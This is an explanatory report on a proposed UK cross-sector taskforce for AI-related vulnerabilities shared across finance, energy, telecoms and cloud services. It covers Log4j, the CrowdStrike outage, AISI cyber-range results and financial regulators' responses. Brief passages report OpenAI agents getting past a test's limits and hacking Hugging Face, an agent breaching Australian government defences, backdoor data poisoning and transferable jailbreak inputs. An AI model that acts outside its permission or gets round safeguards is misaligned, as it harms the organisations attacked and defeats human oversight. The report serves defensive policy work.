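# A cross-sector government taskforce on AI risk and resilience, and how it could handle vulnerabilities shared by several industries

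## What a cross-sector AI taskforce is and which bodies it would bring together

A cross-sector AI taskforce is a group of officials from several public bodies who deal with AI-related weaknesses that affect more than one industry. Its core members would be a cyber agency (the government's technical authority on cyber security), an AI security institute (a government body that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models), policy departments and sector regulators. Each regulator has legal powers over one industry, such as finance, energy or telecoms. Operators, the organisations that run services others depend on, would also take part. A taskforce usually has no legal powers of its own. Its purpose is to get information held by one body to another that can act on it.

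The taskforce addresses shared vulnerabilities. A shared vulnerability is a single weakness in software, a supplier or an AI model that exposes organisations in several industries at the same time. For example, a bank, a hospital and an electricity network may all run the same faulty program. Each answers to a different regulator, which has no particular reason to know what the other two have found.

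### The British proposal

The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), which the Treasury published on 14 July 2026, proposes such a taskforce for the UK. Harriet Rees, group chief information officer at Starling Bank, and Rohit Dhawan, head of AI and advanced analytics at Lloyds Banking Group, wrote the plan as the government's "AI Champions" for finance. Under the terms in *AI Champions appointed to help City safely seize AI opportunities*, they are independent advisers who report to the Economic Secretary, a junior Treasury minister. Their plan is about how banks can adopt AI, and the taskforce appears at the very end, among suggestions that reach beyond finance.

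Rees and Dhawan suggested that the Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) consider setting up a cross-sector "AI Risk and Resilience Taskforce", with support from the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber agency. They cited "critical coordination gaps" over frontier AI and gave one example, Mythos, a model from the US developer Anthropic. Anthropic had delayed the model's public release after Mythos found thousands of security flaws in widely used software, as Computer Weekly reported in *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*. Rees and Dhawan do not specify the gaps, but they note that weaknesses that emerge outside finance can still affect financial firms, and a bank has no obvious way of learning what a telecoms company or a cloud provider has just found.

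The taskforce would have two jobs. The first is to map how an AI-related failure could spread between finance, energy, telecoms, cloud services and digital infrastructure. A coordinating authority, for which Rees and Dhawan suggested DSIT, would do this with public bodies and companies, drawing on research from AISI and the NCSC. The second is to test whether existing contingency plans would hold if AI disrupted several critical sectors at once. Government, regulators and industry would do this by adding such scenarios to the country's current resilience exercises. Rees and Dhawan said that the exercises need not create new regulatory expectations, and that an existing coordination group could take on the whole task if that were more efficient. The proposal covers only preparation, not running the response to a live vulnerability.

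As of early December 2026, the taskforce appears to remain a proposal. On its page for Rees and Dhawan's *AI Adoption Plan* (2026), the government wrote that it "accepts the recommendations for government". That acceptance probably doesn't cover the taskforce, because there are ten recommendations by the page's count and the taskforce is not one of them. The law firm Freshfields's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) separates those ten from three "broader considerations" for the government's wider AI strategy, and the taskforce is the last of the three. The trade association techUK expected work on the plan to continue after the change of government that came days later. Its *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) told members to watch three workstreams, on financial advice from chatbots, assurance of AI suppliers and payments by AI agents, but did not include the taskforce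 among them.

### After the break-up of the technology department

The proposal has also lost one of its two sponsors, because a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT in the week after publication. According to the official fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. Telecoms and cyber policy went to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). *Andy Burnham signals continuity on UK cyber policy* (The Record, 2026) points out that this separated AI security from the cyber brief for the first time. SC Magazine UK reports the same allocation. The NCSC stayed within the intelligence agency GCHQ.

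On a taskforce, DSIT's single seat would therefore become two, held by departments with different ministers. The Record reported warnings from industry figures that the split threw away the department's main strength, which was having data, digital capability and AI together. There is some continuity, since Liz Lloyd, the cyber minister at DSIT, kept the cyber brief at DCMS. But nobody has taken on the role of coordinating authority that Rees and Dhawan had proposed for DSIT. The Cabinet Office now houses a separate body with a similar name, the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce. Its chair is Lord Vallance, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026).

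It is also doubtful that the state was well coordinated before July. In February 2026 the government was asked in Parliament what mechanisms coordinated its preparations across departments for a loss of control over AI. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT and now the AI minister, replied on 5 March in a written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026). He cited AISI's research and a fund of up to £27 million for work on alignment, but named no coordinating body. Ministers often answer such questions narrowly, so the omission is weak evidence of a gap.

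Ministers have since assembled parts of what the taskforce would contain. On 12 October 2026 Narayan announced that DCMS, the NCSC and AISI would jointly develop ways to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents, AI systems that carry out complex tasks with little human supervision. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* adds that the security minister, Dan Jarvis, would lead a separate cross-government programme against cyber attacks. On 30 November Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he told MPs the same day that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyber attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. None of these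 arrangements has the job of mapping how the industries depend on one another.

### What each member knows and may do

The NCSC handled more than 200 nationally significant incidents in a year, twice as many as the year before, and hostile states were behind most of them, Computer Weekly reported. It uses what it learns from attacks in its guidance, in Cyber Essentials (a certification scheme for basic protections) and in Early Warning (a service that alerts organisations to threats on their networks). However, it cannot order a company to install a fix.

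AISI studies AI models, sometimes before the public can use them. In an open letter to business leaders in April 2026, Liz Kendall, then a cabinet minister, reported its finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* also gives AISI's estimate that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, down from every eight months not long before. Some of AISI's other work is closer to the mapping that Rees and Dhawan want. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* describes how its Societal Resilience team tracks which sectors use frontier AI and for which tasks, including unapproved uses. The team's priorities include overreliance on AI in energy grids and telecoms networks, and instability in financial markets as AI agents react to one another.

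AISI's weak point is that it has been able to test the newest American models only when their makers and the US government allow it. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the Trump administration had temporarily blocked testing bodies outside the US from accessing such models, and that AISI had resumed testing them by October, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A taskforce that relied on AISI for early warning would lose some of that warning whenever access was blocked again.

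Sector regulators would bring legal powers. The UK's financial regulators have binding rules on operational resilience, a firm's ability to keep its important services running through a disruption, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services*. Since July 2026 they have also overseen four suppliers that the government has designated as "critical third parties" to finance. techUK names them as AWS, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Oracle, and says this is the first time that UK financial regulators have supervised firms outside finance. These powers cover only the regulators' own industry, so the Bank of England can press a cloud company over its service to banks but not over its service to hospitals.

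Departments write policy, take bills through Parliament and plan for emergencies. They also run public services, and in November an attack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, though the investigation was still under way. According to 10 Downing Street, he asked for a rapid review of every department's cyber defences.

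Operators know which software and models they run and what breaks if they switch them off, and no official has that knowledge. They also have to install the repair. The government's own systems give some idea of how much this step can matter. In a speech covered by Infosecurity Magazine, Narayan said that a central monitoring service had helped to cut the time departments take to fix a known weakness from 50 days to eight. Another of Rees and Dhawan's recommendations takes into account that companies may be reluctant to tell others about their failures. Financial firms would pool reports of AI incidents and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) in a repository that leaves out the firms' names, possibly with support from the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a finance forum that the Bank of England co-chairs.

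### Three things that "AI vulnerability" can mean

Officials and journalists use the phrase for three quite different problems, and each needs a different member of the taskforce to take the lead.

Most often they mean an ordinary software flaw, perhaps twenty years old and unrelated to AI, that somebody uses AI to find or exploit. AI brings more of these flaws to light and lets attackers use them sooner. It also helps defenders. Two government pilots with frontier models helped to find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in public systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The supplier writes a patch and operators install it, a familiar process on which the NCSC has advised for years.

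In other cases the AI model itself is at fault. AISI has run what Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of 10 June, called the largest red-teaming study of AI agents to date. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the study found tens of thousands across finance, healthcare and customer support. That count is a poor measure of severity, since testers may reach one underlying weakness by many routes. AISI has also studied backdoor data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in a model's training data so that the model misbehaves when triggered. If a bank and a hospital build on the same model, an attack that works against one may well work against the other. Operators can limit what the model can access, but generally only its developer can change the model, so AISI, which works with developers, matters more here than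 the NCSC.

The last sense is an AI agent that acts outside its permission. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, asked Narayan about the incident in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), including whether the reporting requirements were adequate. By October an OpenAI agent had also breached Australian government defences, which Narayan raised in a speech reported in Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*. Patching comes too late to stop an agent that is already loose, so somebody has to halt it, and the company that runs it may be in another country. The Cabinet Office expects that a major incident of this sort could move faster and spread wider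 than the emergencies governments normally plan for.

An errant agent may well use a shared vulnerability to get into a system, but the agent is a separate problem. A single event can therefore involve all three problems, and a taskforce whose members understood only software flaws would lack the expertise for the other two.

### Convening power and legal power

A taskforce could use convening power, which is the ability to bring bodies together and ask them to act. For example, it could ask a water company, a bank and a data centre to check for the same flaw on the same afternoon. Ordering them to check, with a penalty for refusing, takes legal power. For that, a regulator or a minister would need an Act of Parliament that covers each of the three.

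A government can set up a voluntary taskforce immediately, without legislation, and can invite companies that no regulator covers. Firms may also talk more freely to a body that cannot fine them. But companies can decline to take part, whether because they have something to hide or because they are busy. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis and relied heavily on voluntary commitments from AI companies (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*).

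A taskforce can act through the powers of its members. If the NCSC reports a flaw to the taskforce, the financial regulators can act on it under their own rules that day. The taskforce cannot do this where no member has the necessary power, which is currently the case with AI developers. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before Parliament at the end of November 2026, would fill some of the gaps. It would bring data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT under cyber security rules, require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, and let ministers issue directions to companies on national security grounds. These duties would fall mainly on operators and their suppliers.

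In October the government said it would explore adding AI loss of control and the reporting of near misses to the bill's regime. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the package contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on AI developers, and that any reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an incident. Burnham's statement of 30 November does not resolve her criticism. He "asked" the AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing, which uses only the government's power to convene.

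People who agree that shared vulnerabilities need a better response disagree about how to organise one, and they take four main positions:

- Sector regulators should keep the lead, because they already have legal powers and know the firms they supervise.
- A taskforce at the centre of government should take charge, because only the centre can see across every industry and call on every department.
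- AI developers and operators should run a standing exchange of warnings and fixes, because they hold the technical facts and can act on them first.
- Parliament should create legal duties and a single AI regulator, because a developer can turn down a request.

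## How one weakness can expose several industries at once

Largely unrelated industries often depend on the same technology. A shared vulnerability can reach them through a software component used in many products, a supplier that serves many operators, or an AI model that many services run on. These routes differ in who can fix the weakness and how hard it is to find everyone who has it.

### A common software component

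Programmers rarely write a whole product themselves. They use ready-made components, many of them free, for routine jobs such as playing a video or encrypting a connection. A flaw in a component spreads as one company builds the component into a product, a second company builds that product into a larger one, and an operator buys the result. The operator often has no list of the components inside it.

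The best-known case is Log4j, a free component that keeps a record of events in software written in Java. A flaw made public in December 2021 let attackers take over a machine by getting Log4j to record a specially written line of text. The volunteers who maintained Log4j soon released a fix, but every company that had built Log4j into a product had to issue its own update, and every operator had to work out which of its products contained it. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported in 2022 that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours on the response. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

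No single company could have told a government where Log4j was used. To help, a taskforce would have needed an inventory of each industry's software components, made in advance, but few operators had one.

### A common supplier: the CrowdStrike outage

A supplier can send the same fault to all its customers at once. This happened by accident on 19 July 2024, when the US security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update.

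CrowdStrike sells a program called Falcon, which watches computers for signs of intrusion. To do so it runs in the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, where a crash brings down the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files that describe new attack techniques. The failure went as follows:

1. At 04:09 UTC CrowdStrike released a new file for Windows computers. The file relied on 21 pieces of input, but the Falcon program supplied only 20.
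2. When Falcon looked for the missing piece, it read from a part of memory that it should not have touched, and Windows crashed.
3. Falcon loads when a computer starts, so many machines crashed again each time they restarted.
4. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That protected computers that had not yet received it, but a machine that kept crashing could not download the correction.
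5. Staff had to start many of the affected machines in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. Where the disk was encrypted, they also needed a recovery key.

Microsoft estimated that the update had hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was disproportionate because CrowdStrike's customers included many large organisations that run essential services. Airlines grounded flights, and Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 over five days. Hospitals postponed procedures, many GP practices in England lost access to patient records, banks reported disruption and Sky News went off air. On 25 July, six days after the update, CrowdStrike said that 97% of its Windows installations were running again. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft.

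CrowdStrike knew the cause within about an hour, so almost all the delay came from the repair. A taskforce could not have found the fault much sooner, but it might have given hospitals, airlines and banks the same information at the same time and helped decide where to send scarce technicians first.

An attacker who gained control of a supplier's updates could use them to reach customers in several industries at once. In 2020 hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, and about 18,000 customers installed it.

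### A common AI model

The third, newer route is through a shared AI model. A developer trains a model and sells access to it, often through a cloud company. Software firms build products on the model, such as a tool that summarises medical notes or one that reviews loan applications. Hospitals and banks buy those products, sometimes without knowing which model the products use. Any flaw in the model can then recur wherever it is used.

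One kind of fault is an ordinary error, such as a tendency to overlook exceptions in long documents. A model with this fault might leave an allergy out of a summary in a hospital and miss a condition in a contract at a bank. Such errors are harder to notice than a crash because they happen only some of the time. Each operator sees a few odd results and may blame its own staff or data. The pattern appears only when somebody compares results from several industries, which is a good reason to pool reports of near misses.

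The other kind is a weakness in the model's safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop it helping with harmful requests or obeying an outsider's instructions. A method of bypassing them may work in other products built on the same model and against models from other developers. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues developed inputs that bypassed the safeguards of openly available models. The same inputs also worked, with varying success, against commercial models whose internal workings the researchers could not see.

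Buying from different developers gives less protection than it seems to, because their models can share weaknesses. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that when two models both answered wrongly on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This laboratory result doesn't establish how often a fault would cause harm in several industries at once. But the exposure is growing, and the NCSC assessed in 2025 that the spread of AI models through critical infrastructure would give attackers more targets.

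How a developer can fix a weakness in a model depends on how it distributes the model. If customers use the model over the internet, the developer can change it for all of them at once, though this exposes them to the risk of a bad update, as CrowdStrike's customers were. Some developers instead publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These developers cannot recall the downloaded copies, and users can remove the safeguards.

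### What AI adds to the search for flaws

Finding a serious flaw in widely used software once took a skilled person weeks or months, which limited how many shared vulnerabilities were found. Evidence from 2026 suggests that this limit is weakening.

In April Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview, whose release it had delayed, had found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another, 16 years old, was in FFmpeg, a video component used in many products. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without detecting the flaw.

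These were a company's claims about its own product, and outsiders could check only a few of them. Anthropic was telling the software's maintainers first, and they had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws when it made the announcement. Anthropic asked professional security reviewers to check 198 of the reports, and their severity ratings exactly matched the model's in 89% of cases. The total is therefore unlikely to be mostly false alarms, though 198 reports are a small part of it.

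The ability to find such flaws may not stay with a few companies. According to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber agency, noted that researchers had reproduced many of the Mythos discoveries with cheap open-weight models. Reproducing a discovery is easier than making it, because the researchers know roughly where to look. Still, the directorate concluded that it was no longer safe to assume hostile actors would be many months behind.

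### AISI's tests

AISI has also measured whether a model can carry out a whole attack by itself. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. In the spring of 2026 it tested Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

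Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten attempts. The range had no active defenders, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the simulated company as small and weakly defended. The government therefore learned more from the results about poorly protected firms than about major banks.

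AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In the spring, it estimated that this length was doubling every four to five months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded that trend.

On 1 December AISI published results for a much harder test, Zero Energy, a range that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its defences. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it contained no route that the designers had planted for the attacker to find. The models started with access to the network but no login details, and had to gain control of the Windows systems in the research division.

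AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardened cyber range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but two did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took a little over five hours. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours at a cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

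The models succeeded by forming hypotheses about the protected services, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. A model that can do this doesn't need a list of published flaws, and could find a weakness in a common component before the component's maintainers know of it.

Several features of the test made the attack easier than it would be in practice:

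- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which the public versions have.
- The range had automated protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion.
- One of Windows' main protections for stored passwords was off, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The systems lacked any security updates issued from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the set-up let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first.

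AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is reasonable as a description of the models' skill, since they might have done better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide, but the findings don't establish a minimum success rate against real companies. Help Net Security quotes a narrower judgement from Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, but did not think the test proved that they could reliably break into any well-defended network.

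Haigh expected models with abilities like Astra's to be openly available during 2027, because AISI's work suggests that open-weight models are four to six months behind the frontier. An attacker would then not have to get past a developer's safeguards.

### What attackers were doing in autumn 2026

Real attacks in 2026 looked much less sophisticated. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with organisations in several sectors reporting incidents. But none of the weaknesses was new, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

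The attackers were using what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks, which connect an AI model to ordinary hacking tools so that the model can plan a step, read the result and try something else. Security professionals designed these programs to test their own defences, and anyone can download some of them for free. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission in October. Attackers run the frameworks with cheap open-weight models or buy access to commercial models from illegal resellers. Infrawatch, a security intelligence firm, traced 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 machines, though legitimate testers may operate some of them.

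Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* explains the NCSC's point that the frameworks were mostly finding default or leaked passwords, incorrectly set up systems, and poorly protected connections between programs, rather than exploiting known software flaws. Suppliers cannot issue a patch to fix a password that an employee has left in public view.

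Separate mistakes by different organisations can have a similar effect to a shared vulnerability, though they are not one in the strict sense. A human attacker has to choose whom to investigate, whereas a framework can check thousands of organisations for the same kind of mistake with little effort. A hospital and a water company could both suffer break-ins in the same week, even with no component, supplier or model in common. A map of how industries depend on one another would not predict this.

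In the year to 31 August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, helped with 337 and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to its annual review. An earlier year had more than 200 nationally significant attacks, but the two figures may not be comparable, and the review period ended before the rise that the NCSC dates from September. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88% of incidents among large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and flaws in remote access services. According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, none of the AI use that the NCSC saw in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack.

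The AISI and NCSC findings are compatible, since AISI tested the best models available without safeguards, while the NCSC described what criminals and hostile states were using, mostly older or cheaper models. The NCSC's figures are also biased towards attacks that are easy to detect. It says that the frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to spot, but an attacker who used a frontier model to find an unknown flaw and then moved quietly would be less likely to appear in its figures. The November finding is therefore good evidence about most attacks but weak evidence that more advanced ones are absent.

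### Finding flaws or fixing them

People disagree about whether a taskforce should focus on finding flaws or fixing them. The government needs to discover flaws before attackers do if finding them is the main difficulty. But if the main difficulty is fixing them, more discoveries could make matters worse by adding to a list that operators already cannot get through.

The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD supports the case for concentrating on finding vulnerabilities. Generations of expert reviewers had missed it, and operators could not have fixed a problem nobody knew about. Frontier models now let defenders search the components every industry relies on, and for a few months defenders may have better tools than most attackers. The government has begun using these models to examine its own code through Project DROMOS, an NCSC scheme. Its pilot found hundreds of potential issues, according to techUK's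 *NCSC Annual Review*.

Such a taskforce would be small and secretive. Its most important members would be AISI, the NCSC and the AI developers. It would depend on early access to new models, which the US government has already interrupted once. It would also need an inventory of the software components each industry uses, which was missing for Log4j, so that it could first search the components shared by the most industries. Legal powers over operators would matter less, because operators would have nothing to do for most of the process.

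Those who think fixing flaws is the problem can cite nearly everything the NCSC has observed in real attacks. Even state-linked intruders often used flaws for which victims had not installed an available patch in time. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers old flaws. Finding flaws also creates work before anyone writes a patch. In one government pilot, a series of AI agents examined code and challenged one another's findings, but a team member still had to check the results by hand and weed out false alarms.

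Attackers can also study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, then exploit that flaw in systems that haven't installed the patch. In 2025, the NCSC expected AI tools to increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes. After the Zero Energy test, it advised patching within hours rather than days.

That advice is difficult to reconcile with the CrowdStrike outage, which began with an automatic security update that reached millions of machines almost at once. Testing each update first leaves an operator open to attackers for longer, but installing everything immediately may bring down its service. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, according to Martin. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that attackers can let AI agents try anything,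 while defenders have to avoid breaking the systems they protect. Since the outage, CrowdStrike has begun releasing such updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines. This limits the damage from a faulty update but delays protection for the last customers to be updated.

If fixing flaws is the bottleneck, a taskforce needs different members and probably more power. It would have to choose which few of several hundred flaws operators should deal with first, and it would need the operators' engineers to tell it which systems they can safely restart. Sector regulators would become central because they can require a firm to act and can also accept a planned interruption to its service. The taskforce could agree the order in which industries install updates, so that a bad update didn't reach every hospital and ambulance service in a region on the same night. Some old equipment cannot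 be updated at all, so its owners would need money to replace it.

The evidence to December 2026 suggests that fixing flaws is a larger problem than finding them for most organisations, but finding them early still matters. Suppose a frontier model discovers a flaw in January, and an open-weight model that could discover it appears in June. If the supplier takes two months to write a patch, operators have three months to install it before attackers gain the same ability. If nobody had looked in January, operators would have had no time to install a patch before then. The early search helps only to the extent that operators complete repairs in that time, so a taskforce would have to match the number of flaws it looks for to the number that suppliers and operators can handle.

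Whitehouse wants suppliers to write software that rules out common memory errors and contains the damage when something fails. According to techUK, the NCSC believes that finding and manually patching every flaw cannot keep pace with AI, and that the long-term aim should be technology that prevents whole classes of flaws. This would leave fewer flaws to find and fix, but it does little for the old systems that hospitals, factories and electricity networks already run. The NCSC expects attackers to concentrate on those systems. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* covers a speech in which the NCSC's chief executive warned that, by 2028, attackers will probably be using AI to exploit known flaws in old technology across critical infrastructure.

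## The case for leaving the lead with sector regulators

If most organisations find it harder to repair flaws than to discover them, the lead should arguably go to whoever can judge repairs and require them, which in most industries is the sector regulator. Each regulator would run the response in its own industry, with advice from the NCSC and AISI. Supporters of this arrangement worry that a central taskforce would only add another step between the people who find a flaw and the people who have to fix it.

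### Judging what a repair will cost

Installing the same patch can be trivial in one industry and dangerous in another. A bank can usually restart its website at three in the morning to install it. But a hospital laboratory may be testing blood for an emergency operation at that hour, and a water company may have to run its pumps by hand while its control system restarts. Whoever sets the deadline for a patch needs to know what depends on the software in each industry.

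Financial regulators already collect much of this information. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. Both require firms to keep their important business services within "impact tolerances", even under severe but plausible disruption (Oakes, 2025). An impact tolerance is the most disruption a service can undergo before the harm becomes intolerable. A supervisor who knows a bank's tolerance for payments can estimate how long the bank could stop them to install an urgent update.

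Such decisions are getting harder. Attackers can use frontier models to turn a newly published patch into a working attack within hours, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's commentary *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026). But patching in a hurry risks a repeat of the CrowdStrike outage, and a firm that disconnects a system to contain an attack may exceed its impact tolerance. Regulators can tell firms in advance how they would treat a firm that exceeded its tolerance for this reason, whereas a taskforce without legal powers could not make promises about enforcement.

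Regulators can also punish firms and individuals. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new IT system and locked many of them out of their accounts. The FCA and PRA fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620, in part because he had relied on a supplier's confirmations that were partly statements of intent rather than assurances. A finance executive who receives a warning about a shared vulnerability knows that the regulator may later ask what they did about it.

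### The joint statement of May 2026

The regulators were able to respond to Mythos under their existing powers, without waiting for Parliament. On 15 May 2026, the month after Anthropic announced the model's discoveries, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. They judged that current models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. They wanted boards to understand the risk and to take account of old systems that suppliers no longer support. They also wanted firms to track the outside software in their networks, including open-source components, and to be able to fix large numbers of flaws at once.

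The three authorities wrote in a footnote that they did not intend to introduce new expectations. Supporters of regulator-led responses can take this as a sign that well-designed general rules already cover a new threat. But the statement set no deadline for any repair, and it did not change whether a bank with a backlog of patches was in breach of the rules.

Regulated firms mostly like this approach. At three roundtables in late 2025, participants supported the PRA's framework, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI, according to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026). But firms have an interest in avoiding new rules, and the roundtables took place before Mythos. In January 2026 the Commons Treasury Committee criticised the financial authorities for waiting to see what AI would do, and asked for AI-specific stress tests.

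The regulators have since opened a joint consultation on more specific guidance about cyber resilience, which runs from 19 November to 26 February 2027. The guidance again contains no new rules, but supervisors would use it to judge whether firms and their senior managers had met the existing ones. Boards would receive information on their firms' backlogs of unpatched flaws, according to A&O Shearman. The regulators expect firms to review their arrangements and fill gaps as a result, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations For Firms On Cyber Risk And Resilience* (2026). The phrase "no new expectations" therefore probably understates how much pressure a supervisor can apply.

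### How financial firms and regulators work together

Much of the joint work takes place in the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), a partnership between the financial authorities, the industry and the trade association UK Finance, according to FF News' *SIMEX 24*. Its members are senior executives from the most systemically important firms in retail banking, wholesale markets, insurance and market infrastructure, UK Finance says. CMORG is in effect a taskforce for one industry. It cannot issue orders, but its meetings bring firms together with regulators who have that power.

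CMORG created an AI Taskforce in 2024 because members were concerned that the rapid adoption of generative AI was creating risks for the whole sector. In June 2026 CMORG published guidance on frontier AI. Firms may have to fix flaws in days, or in some cases hours, rather than weeks, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). CMORG advised firms to agree emergency repair procedures in advance, and to use other protections where they cannot patch immediately. It also told them to plan for large-scale, coordinated patching across connected systems, as reported in Financial Institutions News' *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026). A vulnerability shared by several industries would require something close to this, but CMORG's guidance covers only finance.

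In 2024, CMORG also simulated an infrastructure failure so serious that the whole sector had to shut down and restart. In October 2026 it simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The financial authorities scheduled another exercise for December, on how they would coordinate their own response to several simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI. The Bank will also include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 stress test of operational resilience, which partly meets the Treasury Committee's request.

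These exercises are limited evidence. According to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, systemic firms take part in the stress test voluntarily and in rotation, and the Bank will not publish findings from the 2026 test, on cloud and supplier failure, until summer 2027. It is too early to know whether finance could carry out an emergency repair across many firms, rather than just plan one.

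### The Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum

The Bank launched a narrower group, the Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum, in July 2026, where members discuss how they use frontier AI to defend themselves. According to the Bank of England's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026), the forum brings together systemically important deposit-takers and market infrastructures, such as payment and settlement systems, from groups headquartered in the UK. The FCA, the Treasury and the NCSC also attend. By that description, the forum excludes insurers and the British arms of foreign banks, so it does not cover even all of finance.

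The Bank has published little about the forum's rules on sharing. It describes the aim as "safe and responsible sharing" and releases general themes without attributing remarks to particular firms. In its public description, the Bank does not say whether a member may pass on another member's discovery to a supplier, or to a hospital that runs the same software.

CMORG's practice gives some idea of how such rules can work. Its AI guidance of May 2025, which appeared in FS-ISAC's *CMORG AI Taskforce Publishes AI Guidance* (2025), was labelled "clear" under the Traffic Light Protocol, which tells recipients how widely they may share a document. "Clear" allows unlimited sharing, while "red", the strictest label, restricts information to the people in the conversation. General advice can easily be labelled "clear", but a report of an unpatched flaw usually needs a much stricter label.

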